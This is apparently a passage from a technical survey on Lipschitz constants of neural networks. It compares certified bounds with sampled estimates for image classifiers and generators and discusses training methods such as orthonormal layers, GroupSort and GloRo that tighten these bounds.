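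Goodfellow's second argument is that when a sigmoid unit's input is far from zero, its slope can be so small that the computer rounds it to exactly zero, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens. Goodfellow's summary is that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) accepted the criticism and described CLEVER as having a soundness problem.

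Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who designed CLEVER, replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They point out that CLEVER uses the class scores before the final softmax, which avoids saturation in the last layer. They also say that CLEVER is a tool for network designers, who know what their network does to its input. If the network rounds its input with a staircase function, the designer can skip that step during backpropagation and use the gradient of the rest of the network, evaluated at the rounded input.

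They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier, using JPEG compression and rounding colours to 3 bits to hide its gradients. If these steps had made CLEVER overestimate robustness, its safe distance would have risen. Instead, the average for random target classes fell from 0.36 to 0.28 with compression and to 0.26 with rounding.

The reply works for a staircase that someone added as a separate layer, but the result is the sensitivity of the network behind the staircase, not the Lipschitz constant of the complete function. If training has built a steep ramp into the weights, there is no separate layer to skip, and the designer may not know the ramp exists.

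Image generators can learn something similar. *Few-shot Image Generation with Mixup-based Distance Learning* (2021), which trains GANs on very few pictures, reports "stairlike" transitions in earlier methods, where the image stays almost the same and then changes abruptly as the code moves steadily. The paper splits each of 5,000 paths into ten parts and reports the mean and standard deviation of the perceptual change across the parts. The standard deviation measures how uneven the change is from part to part, but each part still averages over a tenth of the path.

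### Saturated pixels

Part of the reply to Goodfellow doesn't carry over to generators, because they usually end in a sigmoid or tanh. Measuring the values before this final layer, as CLEVER does with class scores, doesn't show how much the image changes, because the image is the layer's output. Dividing the result by 4 to account for a sigmoid doesn't give a lower bound, since the sigmoid's slope at the sampled codes may be far below its maximum of ¼.

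A sigmoid pixel with value s has slope s(1 − s) with respect to its input. The slope is 0.25 at mid-grey but only about 0.01 at a value of 0.99. In a picture of a digit, most pixels are close to black or white, so the generator's output layer is nearly flat at a typical code. A pixel that passes through grey elsewhere in the region can be 25 times as sensitive there, even if its input changes no faster.

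Rounding adds little to the underestimate. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 for inputs above about 17, and tanh rounds to exactly ±1 for inputs beyond about ±9. Backpropagation then returns a slope of zero where the true slope is below a ten-millionth. This error matters only if the sigmoid's input changes extremely fast with the code. The larger error comes from sampling only saturated codes and missing the narrow band where the pixel switches.

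ZLip avoids this problem because it allows for the full slope of ¼ whenever a pixel's input could be zero, even if no sampled code makes it zero.

### Why separated modes make a generator steep

The theorem of Salmona and colleagues shows that steep areas don't require a contrived staircase. It applies to any generator g with Euclidean Lipschitz constant L and standard Gaussian codes. Choose a set A of images and let P(A) be the probability that the generator produces one of them. The theorem states that

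L × (probability density on the boundary of A) ≥ φ(Φ⁻¹(P(A))),

where φ is the standard normal density, Φ is its cumulative distribution, and the density on the left is summed over the whole boundary.

The codes that produce images in A have total probability P(A), and by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality any set with that probability has a boundary of at least the size on the right. The generator maps every code in a thin shell of thickness r/L around this set to an image within distance r of A, so the images outside A but within r of it have at least the shell's probability. Dividing by r and letting r go to zero gives the theorem. If the generator splits its images into two common groups with few images in between, the boundary density is small and L must be large.

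This theorem implies the minimum constant given earlier for two equal Gaussian clouds, σ·exp(D²/8σ²), where σ is the standard deviation and D is the distance between the centres. Let A be the half of image space nearer to one centre. Then P(A) is ½ and the right side is φ(0) = 1/√(2π). The density on the dividing plane is exp(−D²/8σ²)/(σ√(2π)), and dividing φ(0) by this density gives the minimum.

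This minimum is lower when the clouds hold unequal numbers of images. If one cloud holds a tenth of the images, the minimum falls to 44% of its value for equal clouds.

Tam, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Gradient Barriers in Pushforward Deep Generative Models*, proved a related result that also says where the steep codes are. It doesn't assume that a global Lipschitz constant exists. If a gap of width Δ separates two groups of images, each with probability at least b, then

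(probability of landing in the gap) × (average Jacobian norm of the codes that land there) ≥ Δ · φ(Φ⁻¹(b)).

The right side doesn't depend on how many codes land in the gap, so halving that number doubles the lower limit on their average steepness. A nearly empty gap therefore makes its codes both rare and steep.

How much this affects image generators depends on the data. Salmona and colleagues consider it an open question whether natural images form well-separated modes. When they trained models on MNIST's 3s and 7s, the images did not form strongly separated groups.

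### Two modes at a distance of 10

The smallest example has one code number and one pixel value, σ = 1 and D = 10, so the modes lie at −5 and 5. The generator that keeps the order of the codes is T(z) = F⁻¹(Φ(z)), where F is the cumulative distribution of the mixture. With f for the mixture's density, its slope is

T′(z) = φ(z)/f(T(z)).

At the midpoint, the slope is exp(12.5), or about 268,000, which equals the minimum from the theorem. Salmona and colleagues proved that in one dimension no other generator of the same distribution has a smaller Lipschitz constant.

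| Distance of the output from the midpoint | Slope there | Share of codes that land closer to the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 268,000 | none |
| 0.27 | 134,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 | 6,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 180 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 15 | 2.3% |
| 5 (centre of a mode) | 1.6 | 50% |

Only about 3 codes in 100,000 land within a distance of 1 from the midpoint, and outside that zone the slope is below about 6,000. A sample of 10,000 codes has about a 73% chance of missing the zone entirely, since (1 − 0.0000317)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.73. In half of all such samples, the largest slope found is below about 2,800, or 1% of the true constant. It takes around 95,000 codes to have a 95% chance of hitting the zone at least once, and almost 3 million to have the same chance of finding a slope at least half as large as the peak.

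The other estimators also have trouble with this generator:

- **Finite differences.** Even two codes placed exactly on either side of the peak, 0.0001 apart, give a ratio of only about 21,000, because the steep part is narrower than the step.
- **Averages.** The average slope is about 4.6. Path length averages squares, and the average squared slope is about 71,000, almost all of it from codes that a sample of ordinary size would miss. Discarding the steepest 1%, as the standard implementations do, removes every slope above about 30 and leaves an average square of about 14.
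- **CLEVER.** Its 512,000 gradients have only a 42% chance of including one above half the peak. Below the peak, moreover, codes become rarer roughly in proportion to their slope. That pattern resembles a distribution without an upper end, so the sampled maxima contain little information about where the end point lies.
- **Gradient ascent.** The slope rises steadily from both modes towards the midpoint, so ascent can find the peak if its steps become small enough. With three or more modes, it may climb the nearest peak when another is higher.

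Sampling inside small boxes changes the chance of finding a steep slope. About 4% of boxes with radius 0.05 around random codes contain the peak. In such a box, 10,000 uniform samples would almost certainly reach a slope of 6,000, but would reach half the peak slope only about a quarter of the time. In the other 96% of boxes, the true regional constant is much smaller, so a low estimate can be correct.

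A trained generator can avoid the extreme peak by producing a few images between the modes, as the VAEs of Salmona and colleagues did, so the figure of 268,000 for an exact match is not a prediction for trained networks. The result of Tam and colleagues also covers such approximations. If the generator's distribution differs from the target by at most 1% in the probability of any set of images, the codes that land within 2.5 of the midpoint must still have an average slope of at least about 120, compared with about 320 for an exact match.

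## How far apart are certified bounds and local estimates, and how does network size change the gap?

On a small network with two inputs, a certified bound can be about 1.4 times a local estimate. On image classifiers with six hidden layers, the same method gives bounds up to almost 10 million times the estimate. Most of this increase in the ratio comes from depth. No one appears to have published both a certified bound and a local estimate for the same image generator, so the evidence on generators is indirect.

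### Two parts of the gap

A gap can arise because the bound is too high or because the estimate is too low:

bound / estimate = (bound / true constant) × (true constant / estimate).

The gap, measured as the bound divided by the estimate, is the product of two factors. The bound divided by the true constant shows how loose the bound is, and the true constant divided by the estimate shows how much the estimate understates the constant. For the toy generator g(z) = (z, |z|), with a bound of 3, a true constant of 2 and an estimate of 1, the gap is 1.5 × 2 = 3. Without the true constant, or something close to it, we know only the product.

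Many studies divide a bound for all inputs by an estimate made near a few inputs. Even if both numbers were exact, this ratio could be large, because the true constant for all inputs can be much larger than the true constant near those few. Xu and Sivaranjani's results for an MNIST classifier suggest how much the choice of region can matter. They computed the distance within which the predicted class provably cannot change, which is inversely proportional to the Lipschitz bound. Their regional bounds gave distances that were, on average, 6.14 times as long as those from the product of layer norms.

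### Where nearly exact values exist

Jordan and Dimakis trained a network with two inputs and six hidden layers of 100 ReLU units to tell whether a point lies inside a circle. In 2021 they used this network to compare ZLip and CLEVER with the exact solver LipMIP, which they sped up by starting it from ZLip's forward ranges. The table gives averages over boxes around 64 test points.

| Radius | Solver | ZLip | CLEVER | ZLip / solver | Solver / CLEVER |
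|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 262 | 298 | 295 | 1.14 | 0.89 |
| 0.05 | 369 | 422 | 361 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 455 | 617 | 439 | 1.36 | 1.04 |
| 0.25 | 891 | 1,550 | 465 | 1.74 | 1.92 |
| 0.5 | 2,510 | 3,700 | 672 | 1.47 | 3.74 |
| 1 | 6,490 | 5,810 | 904 | 0.90 | 7.18 |

At radius 0.1, ZLip's bound is 1.4 times CLEVER's estimate. Nearly all of the gap comes from looseness in ZLip, which is 36% too high, while CLEVER is less than 4% too low.

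At larger radii the solver reached its two-minute limit and returned the best upper bound it had found, so the last two columns give bounds instead of exact values. At radius 0.25, ZLip is at least 1.74 times too high and CLEVER is at most 1.92 times too low. At radius 1, the solver's bound is looser than ZLip's. Jordan and Dimakis suggest using CLEVER in place of the true constant in these cases, which is reasonable with only two inputs because random samples cover the box densely. By that estimate, ZLip is about 6 times too high at radius 1.

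At radius 0.01, CLEVER's average is 13% above the solver's 262, which suggests that CLEVER overshot, but the 262 may be a misprint. The same solver started from plain intervals gave 297, close to both ZLip and CLEVER, and the gradient hardly varies in such a small box, so all the methods should nearly agree. Jordan and Dimakis's 2020 comparison, in which CLEVER was too high on one set of small networks, is better evidence that it can overshoot.

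*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) gives a second small example, a classifier with two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units, trained on 45 points. The largest Jacobian norm was 136 at those points and 144 on a grid of a million points, and the product of layer norms was 389. If the grid value is close to the true Lipschitz constant, the product is about 2.7 times the true constant and the estimate from 45 points is about 6% too low.

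The estimate did well because the classifier is steepest at the boundaries between classes, and in this example the training points lie close to those boundaries. A generator may be steepest at codes between modes, where random samples rarely fall, so the same kind of estimate may be less accurate for it.

### Image classifiers

Jordan and Dimakis also compared the methods on fully connected classifiers of three sizes: tiny (two hidden layers of 20 units), small (three layers of 100) and medium (six layers of 100). They trained each network both normally and adversarially, on images altered to cause mistakes. The table gives results for the ReLU networks, averaged over boxes of radius 0.1 around test images. The Lipschitz constant is for the difference between two class scores, with the ℓ∞ norm on the image.

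| Dataset, training | Size | ZLip | LipSDP | CLEVER | ZLip / CLEVER | ZLip / LipSDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | tiny | 5,590 | 2,940 | 11.5 | 490 | 1.9 |
| | small | 93,400 | 15,200 | 9.6 | 9,700 | 6.1 |
| | medium | 17,700,000 | failed | 10.6 | 1,700,000 | – |
| MNIST, adversarial | tiny | 142 | 266 | 1.07 | 130 | 0.5 |
| | small | 5,390 | 935 | 1.85 | 2,900 | 5.8 |
| | medium | 936,000 | 16,400 | 2.26 | 410,000 | 57 |
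| CIFAR-10, normal | tiny | 889 | 851 | 0.61 | 1,500 | 1.0 |
| | small | 63,200 | 7,230 | 1.43 | 44,000 | 8.7 |
| | medium | 21,300,000 | 178,000 | 2.22 | 9,600,000 | 120 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | tiny | 39.5 | 192 | 0.12 | 340 | 0.2 |
| | small | 7,750 | 1,220 | 0.36 | 21,000 | 6.4 |
| | medium | 1,260,000 | 12,600 | 0.52 | 2,400,000 | 100 |

On the normally trained MNIST networks, CLEVER's estimate stays near 10 as network size increases, while ZLip's bound rises more than 3,000-fold. Adversarial training lowers both the estimate and the bound, and in most cases shrinks the gap by a factor of 2 to 4. Even then, the gap grows by at least one order of magnitude with each step up in size for every network, and by two to three for some.

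The gap follows a similar pattern for the tanh networks. On normally trained MNIST classifiers, it rises from about 670 for the tiny network to 5,200 for the small one and 195,000 for the medium one. Unlike in the other networks, CLEVER's estimate also rises sharply, from about 30 for the tiny and small networks to 356 for the medium one, which suggests that the medium network is more sensitive.

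These networks are too large for the exact solver, and Jordan and Dimakis say that the correct values are unclear because CLEVER can be far off when the input has many dimensions. But if two certified bounds are both valid, the higher one is too high by at least the ratio between them. LipSDP's bound covers all inputs, so it also holds on each box. For the adversarially trained medium MNIST network it is 16,400, so ZLip's 936,000 is at least 57 times too high. On the normally trained medium CIFAR-10 network, ZLip's bound is at least 120 times too high.

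These factors assume that Jordan and Dimakis used a valid form of LipSDP and converted its Euclidean bound to the ℓ∞ norm. The conversion multiplies the bound by the square root of the number of pixel values, which is 28 for MNIST. If they left out the conversion, the corrected LipSDP bound for the MNIST network is about 459,000, and ZLip is still too high by a factor of at least 2. The same check on the two medium CIFAR-10 networks also gives a factor of about 2.

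Jordan and Dimakis describe the bounds from ZLip and LipSDP as comparable. That fits the tiny networks, where ZLip sometimes gives the lower bound, but not the medium ones, where ZLip's advantage is speed. On the normally trained medium CIFAR-10 network, ZLip took 1.3 seconds per box, while LipSDP took 80 minutes.

Most of the gap is still unexplained. For the adversarially trained medium MNIST network, the total factor of 410,000 is the product of a proven looseness of 57 and a remaining factor of about 7,300 between LipSDP and CLEVER. That remainder could be looseness in LipSDP, understatement by CLEVER, or a real difference between the boxes and the rest of the input space. On smaller MNIST classifiers, where the exact solver could finish, Nazarov and colleagues found sampled maxima up to about a fifth too low. If CLEVER understates by a similar amount here, almost all of the remainder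 comes from the other two causes.

### Why looseness grows with depth

ZLip's error enters at unstable neurons and then passes through every remaining layer. In the backward pass, each unstable ReLU adds a margin of r/2 to a gradient entry between −r and r. These margins vary independently, so the next weight matrix adds up their absolute effects, whereas many of the contributions cancel in the real network.

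A rough calculation shows how much one layer can add to the gap. Suppose a layer has n unstable neurons and the weights leading out of it in the backward direction are random with standard deviation w. The weights' average absolute value is about 0.8w, so the margins together contribute about n × 0.8w × r/2, or 40wr for 100 neurons. At an actual input, about half of the neurons are on and their contributions have random signs, so the sum is typically about √(n/2) × wr, or 7wr. A layer with 100 unstable neurons therefore inflates the bound about 5.7 times relative to a typical gradient, and the factors multiply from layer to layer.

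The small and medium classifiers differ only in depth, and the medium one's three extra layers widened the gap between ZLip and CLEVER by a factor of 110 to 220, or 4.8 to 6.0 per layer. This matches the crude calculation more closely than expected, since trained weights aren't random and CLEVER isn't the true constant. But the match suggests that ordinary cancellation, which the margins don't account for, is enough to produce gaps of this size.

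The calculation also assumes that every neuron is unstable, which is nearly true in the first layer of these classifiers. With random weights, changing all 784 pixels by up to 0.1 can move a neuron's input by about 63w. The input itself is typically only about 9w in size, because an MNIST image has a Euclidean length of around 9, so almost any neuron can switch within the box.

In the forward pass, unstable neurons also widen the ranges in later layers, which makes more neurons unstable there. If all neurons are stable, extra layers add no error of this kind. Depth is therefore harmful mainly when the region is large.

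On the two-input networks, where regions are easier to handle, the effect of depth appears at greater depth. With boxes of radius 0.1, ZLip gave the lowest certified bounds until the networks reached nine hidden layers. LipSDP's bounds were then tighter, but took about a thousand times as long to compute.

### Depth and the true constant

A bound can also rise with depth because the network itself becomes more sensitive. Khromov and Singh tested this on classifiers with one to five hidden layers of 64 units each, trained on digit-like signals of 40 numbers. They compared the product of layer norms with the largest Jacobian norm on the training data, and fitted each as a power of depth, starting from depth 2.

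For trained networks, the upper bound grew as the 3.33 power of depth and the lower bound as the 2.03 power. From two to five layers, the upper bound grew about 21-fold and the lower bound about 6.4-fold, so the ratio between them grew only about 3.3-fold. Most of the rise in the upper bound therefore accompanied a rise in measured sensitivity, unlike in the MNIST classifiers above, where the CLEVER estimate barely changed.

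Before training, by contrast, the upper bound hardly changed with depth while the sampled Jacobian norm fell roughly tenfold, so the gap widened about 13-fold. Untrained networks are thus a poor guide to how the gap grows in trained ones. The data also cover too few depths to distinguish power-law growth from exponential growth.

Theory has made most progress on random networks. *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) proves bounds that hold with high probability for random ReLU networks. With one hidden layer, the upper and lower bounds match up to a fixed factor. In deeper networks, the factor between them grows exponentially with depth but only logarithmically with width. Although this gap is between two theoretical bounds rather than between a computed bound and a sampled estimate, depth is again the harder problem. *Optimal estimates for the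 $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) extends such results from the Euclidean norm to all $\ell^p$ norms but leaves trained networks to future work.

The largest published gaps occur when the product of layer norms is used to bound very deep classifiers. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, Khromov and Singh found that this product was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the largest Jacobian norm in a sample of 200,000 ImageNet pictures. The product was already around 10²⁷ before training.

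They argue that the sampled value is far closer to the true value, at least for inputs that resemble the data. To test this on a smaller network, ResNet18, they took the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms and averaged them in pairs. The Jacobian norms at the averaged images were higher overall, but by less than a factor of 2. Sample size had a smaller effect. Random subsets of 50,000 images gave a maximum about 21% below that of the full training set, and subsets of 400,000 gave one about 6% below.

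An understatement by a factor of 2 is negligible next to a gap of 40 orders of magnitude, so the product bound is almost useless for predicting how such a network behaves on real images. But these tests only check training images and points between them, so they can't rule out a narrow steep region elsewhere, which a certified bound would have to cover.

Depth alone doesn't determine the size of the gap either. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) estimated local constants by gradient ascent within a distance of 0.15 of an image. For ResNet-110, the estimate was 235 and the product of layer norms was 2.34 × 10¹⁰. That gap is eight orders of magnitude, compared with 40 for ResNet50, even though ResNet-110 has more than twice as many layers. Adding strong noise to the training images lowered the estimate to 3.8 but raised the product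 to 1.32 × 10¹¹, so a higher bound doesn't necessarily mean a more sensitive network. For LiResNet, whose design limits the constant of each layer, the estimate was 22 and the product was 37.

### The effect of width

For a fixed share of unstable neurons, the rough calculation above gives an error per layer of about 0.57√n, so looseness should also grow with width. The gap does widen from the tiny to the small classifier, but the small one also has an extra layer. The calculation predicts that the gap widens about 28-fold, and it widened 20- to 63-fold across the four pairs of ReLU classifiers.

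During training, however, width also changes the function that the network learns. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional classifiers of increasing width on CIFAR-10 and measured the largest Jacobian norm on the training data. In one series, the norm rose from 148 at width 5 to 756 at width 10, then fell to 172 at width 20 and 106 at width 40. The peak occurs where the network has roughly as many parameters as there are training images. A network of that size can only just fit the data and does so with abrupt changes in its output, while a wider network can fit it more smoothly.

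The product of layer norms usually peaks at the same point as the local estimate. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman, 2023) reports this for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and for ResNets on CIFAR-10. Because the bound and the estimate rise and fall together, a wider network doesn't necessarily have a larger gap. Khromov and Singh found an exception in fully connected networks on the 40-number signals, where the upper bound started to rise again at large widths.

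Training can narrow the gap between the lower and upper bounds in a very wide network. With one hidden layer of 256 units, training multiplied the lower bound by 63 and the upper bound by 66, so the ratio of upper to lower bound hardly changed. With 65,536 units, it multiplied the lower bound by 40 and the upper bound by 10, so the ratio fell by a factor of four.

It is unclear whether a generator has a similar peak. These experiments used classifiers, which must fit a label for each image, and no one has repeated them with certified bounds on decoders of different widths.

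### What is known about generators

Jordan and Dimakis (2021) give no local estimates for their sixteen VAEs and GANs, only ZLip's bounds and the much higher ones from Fast-Lip. Both sets of bounds rise as the generators get larger. Jordan and Dimakis think the true constants are probably rising and the bounds are also becoming looser, but we can't tell how much each contributes without a lower bound for the same networks and regions.

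One can still put a rough ceiling on the looseness by estimating how much a generator must change its image to produce different digits. Suppose that two random codes of the small MNIST VAE give digits whose pixel values differ by 120 in total. This is plausible because the pixels of a typical digit add up to about 100 and two digits usually share some strokes. The codes differ by about 3 in their most different coordinate, so the average Jacobian norm along the straight line between them must be at least 120/3 = 40.

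ZLip's average bound for this generator is 681. If the bounds along the line are similar, they are at most about 17 times too high on average. The same reasoning gives a much weaker limit for the MNIST DCGAN, whose average bound is 434,000. Its codes have 100 numbers, so two random codes differ by about 3.9. Its pixels range from −1 to 1, which doubles the difference between images to 240. The average slope must then be at least 240/3.9, or about 62, so the bounds are at most about 7,000 times too high.

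These ceilings depend on the assumption that the generators produce digits about as varied as real ones. They are only ceilings because the true constants may be far above the minimum slope, especially for the DCGAN if its output changes quickly from one digit to another.

Even so, the ceiling on the small VAE's gap is far below the gaps of hundreds or thousands found for small classifiers, probably partly because the region leaves most first-layer neurons stable. With random weights of typical size w, a box of radius 0.05 around a 20-number code changes the input to a first-layer neuron by at most about 0.8w, while that input is typically around 4.5w in size. About one neuron in seven would then be unstable, or three in ten for a 100-number code, compared with nearly all of them in the classifiers. Gaps measured on classifiers therefore shouldn't be applied to generators.

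In 2022, Salmona and colleagues measured the Lipschitz constants of a VAE decoder and a GAN generator, but for a much simpler task. They trained both networks on 50,000 samples from an equal mixture of two Gaussians, using a one-dimensional latent code and a one-dimensional output. The constant is easy to measure in this setting because one can scan the whole range of codes. Both generators had the same architecture, with hidden layers of 128 and 256 units.

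In Salmona and colleagues' experiment, the GAN reached much larger Lipschitz constants than the VAE. The 2021 certified bounds are also far higher for GANs than for VAEs, but those networks differ in structure as well as training. The experiment suggests that training alone can produce a difference in the true constant, so the certified bounds may differ at least partly because the true constants do. Salmona and colleagues suggest that the VAE's constant is smaller because VAE training implicitly limits the decoder's Jacobian, as earlier work found. The less steep VAE produced many outputs between the two modes, whereas the GAN produced few there but missed parts of the distribution.

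As the number of layers increased from two to six, the VAE's constant grew roughly in proportion, while the GAN's training became so unstable that its constant showed no clear trend. Each new layer had twice as many units as the last, so the final hidden layer grew from 128 to 2,048 units, and the experiment can't separate the effects of depth and width. The constants also grew with training time, approximately logarithmically for the VAE. Adding connections that skip layers didn't increase the constant in either model.

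If the true constant of an image decoder also grows only in proportion to depth, while the bound's looseness multiplies with each layer, the gap must widen quickly as decoders get deeper. This is a conjecture from a one-dimensional case. Dividing ZLip's figures by Salmona and colleagues' constants wouldn't measure the gap, because the two sets of numbers come from different networks trained on different data. ZLip's bounds also cover small boxes of codes and sum the changes in 784 or 3,072 pixel values, whereas Salmona and colleagues' constants cover a single output over the whole range of codes. Salmona and colleagues published no constants for the generators they trained on MNIST.

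Other studies estimate local Lipschitz constants for image generators but don't certify bounds. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) samples codes to estimate a separate constant for each of ten MNIST classes, using a GAN that takes the class as an extra input. It does the same for ten ImageNet classes with BigGAN, a much larger generator. It defines the local constant probabilistically, so even a perfect estimate might not hold for every code.

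Estimates for current text-to-image models would be even harder to compare with a certified bound. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) perturbs the inputs of a fast model, Schnell, and its slower reference model, Dev, and averages the resulting change over several random directions. The ratio between the two models' averages varies little with perturbation size, but the averages themselves depend strongly on it. Such a measurement can rank two generators, but dividing a certified bound by it would give a different gap for each perturbation size.

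## Can a generator be trained so that its certified bound is tight?

A network's Lipschitz bound depends on its weights, so training can tighten it. In an ordinary deep network, the product of the layer norms can be many orders of magnitude higher than the true Lipschitz constant, but with suitable layers even this bound comes close. The direct measurements of how close come from classifiers. Researchers have also trained VAEs under Lipschitz limits, but those VAEs reconstruct images less accurately, and a decoder with a small constant can't cleanly separate distinct groups of images.

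### Limiting each layer

*Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) introduced spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value. Every layer then has norm 1, so the product of the layer norms is also 1. Multiplying each of the N layers by M^(1/N) allows a constant of M instead. Miyato and colleagues normalised only the discriminator, to stabilise training, so their GANs have no such limit on the generator, but the same operation works on a generator's layers.

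Power iteration estimates a layer's largest singular value by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector settles on the direction of greatest stretch. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that this estimate approaches the true norm from below. If the iteration stops early, the normalized layer's true norm is slightly above 1, and the product of the estimated norms is no longer a certified bound. Gram iteration, a newer method, avoids this problem by approaching the norm from above.

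Spectral normalisation makes the bound small but not necessarily tight, because it controls only each layer's largest singular value. If ten linear layers each leave a different coordinate unchanged and halve all the others, the product of their norms is 1, but every coordinate is halved at least nine times, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1/512.

Orthonormal layers remove this source of error by making all singular values equal to 1. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, obtain them with an iteration that replaces a matrix A by

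A(I + ½(I − AᵀA)).

Each round changes a singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Anil and colleagues use two or three rounds per training step and 15 or more at the end.

### Sorting instead of switching off

ReLU still shortens any vector with negative entries, because it sets those entries to zero. Anil and colleagues studied networks whose layers all have norm at most 1 and whose activation, like ReLU, acts on each entry separately, never decreases and has a slope of at most 1. They proved that if such a network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the network must be linear.

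Their alternative, GroupSort, divides a layer's outputs into groups and sorts the numbers in each group. Sorting only reorders the entries, so its Jacobian is a permutation matrix and preserves the length of every vector in both the forward and backward passes.

The function |z| shows the difference. With one hidden ReLU layer and norms of at most 1, a network can reach only half its height:

ReLU(z/√2)/√2 + ReLU(−z/√2)/√2 = |z|/2.

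The bound is 1, but the true constant is ½. With GroupSort instead, the first layer produces the pair (z/√2, −z/√2), and sorting turns it into (−|z|/√2, |z|/√2). The last layer subtracts the first entry from the second and divides by √2, which gives |z|. Both layers have norm 1, so the bound is still 1, and the true constant is now also 1.

ReLU can also work if each layer adds its input to its output. For example, x − 2ReLU(x) equals −|x|, whose slope is always 1 or −1. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that these residual networks can approximate any function with one output and a Lipschitz constant of 1. According to Brau and colleagues, no one has proved such a result for functions with several outputs, such as image generators.

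### An exact bound for a widening generator

Orthonormal layers suit generators particularly well because most of a generator's layers widen, and a widening orthonormal layer preserves the length of every input vector. Sorting also preserves length. Before the final activation, a small step in the code therefore changes the output by exactly M times the step's length, at every code and in every direction, so the product of the layer norms is the true Euclidean constant.

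Such a generator is rigid, because a small step in code space must change the image by the same amount in every direction. It can keep the image roughly constant along a direction only by folding code space back and forth, as the function |z| folds the number line at zero.

The bound also stays fairly tight in the generator norms. The Jacobian's columns are orthogonal and equally long, and if they otherwise look random, converting the Euclidean constant to these norms gives an overestimate of only about a quarter. The final sigmoid or tanh can still make the bound loose where pixels are saturated.

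### How tight the bound becomes in trained classifiers

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, used the Lipschitz bounds of image classifiers, called GloRo networks, to train them. A GloRo network has an extra class that means "not certified", which it outputs whenever the product bound can't rule out that a small change to the image would alter the prediction. Since this class is never the correct label, training lowers the bound along with the classification error.

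To test the bound, Leino and colleagues searched for pairs of inputs with the steepest slope between them, starting from 100 random pairs and taking 7,500 optimisation steps. They also searched inside small balls around 100 test images and averaged the results. All constants below are Lipschitz constants of the difference between two class scores, in the Euclidean norm. The GloRo networks in the table use GroupSort activations on pairs.

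| Dataset | Training | Certified bound | Steepest slope found | Average steepest slope near test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 54,000 | 140 | 17.1 |
| MNIST | GloRo | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo | 15.8 | 11.0 | 3.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ordinary | 22,000,000 | 360 | 40.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | GloRo | 12.5 | 5.9 | 0.8 |

The search reached 83% of the certified bound on MNIST, about 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet. On MNIST the bound is at most about 1.2 times the true value, whereas for the ordinary network the bound and the search result differ by a factor of almost 400. Leino and colleagues note that the search gets harder as images get larger, so some of the gap may come from the search missing the true maximum. A latent code of 10 or 20 numbers would be much easier to search, but no one appears to have published this comparison for a generator.

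Near test images, the slopes reached only 6% to 35% of the bound. The bound covers all inputs, so part of that gap may exist because the network is steeper elsewhere. A bound that covers only a region of inputs could still be useful for such a network.

GroupSort seems to matter less for tightness than training against the bound does. When Leino and colleagues used ReLU instead, the search still reached 94% of the bound on MNIST and 43% on Tiny-ImageNet. Performance fell, however, because GroupSort lets a network represent a wider range of functions within a given Lipschitz limit. The share of images classified correctly with a certificate dropped from 62.8% to about 52% on MNIST and from 22.4% to 15.6% on Tiny-ImageNet.

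Brau and colleagues describe several later ways to keep layers orthogonal, including optimisers that never leave the set of orthogonal matrices. LipNeXt, a 2026 design of this kind, scales to billions of parameters. A tight formula gives a guarantee only if the program that evaluates it is sound, and Brau and colleagues also report that a formal verification project found exploitable flaws in GloRo's published code. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a distance within which attacks still succeeded.

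### VAEs with a fixed constant

Barrett and colleagues applied orthonormal layers and GroupSort to both the encoder and the decoder of a VAE. They wanted to guarantee how far an attacker can change an input image without changing its reconstruction by more than r, and that distance depends on both networks.

Let a be the decoder's constant and b the constant of the encoder's mean, both Euclidean. The encoder adds Gaussian noise, and in the simplest version its standard deviations form a fixed vector σ. If the attacker changes the image by δ, the mean code moves by at most b‖δ‖. The two codes also differ because each receives its own random noise. If they end up within r/a of each other, the decoder keeps the reconstructions within r. Markov's inequality limits how often the codes lie farther apart, so the reconstructions stay within r with probability at least p whenever

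‖δ‖ ≤ √((1 − p)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖²) / b.

A second formula, based on the tail of the chi-squared distribution, sometimes gives a larger distance, and one then uses it instead. The guarantee holds for every input image, and every quantity it depends on is known before training.

The guaranteed distances are small. Barrett and colleagues test r = 8 and p = 0.5. With ‖σ‖ = 0.1, the formulas give a distance of 0.22 if both constants are 5 and 0.05 if both are 10. An MNIST image has a Euclidean length of about 9, so a change of 8 in the reconstruction is nearly as large as the digit. In their experiments, attacks needed changes larger than the guaranteed distances, and they acknowledge that the bounds are often loose.

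Some of this looseness is avoidable. The decoder ends in a sigmoid, and Barrett and colleagues treat the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant as 1 when it is ¼. The product is exact up to that layer, but the stated constant for the whole decoder is at least four times too high. With a = 1.25 instead of 5 and their code length of 10, the second formula gives a guaranteed distance of about 1.1 instead of 0.22.

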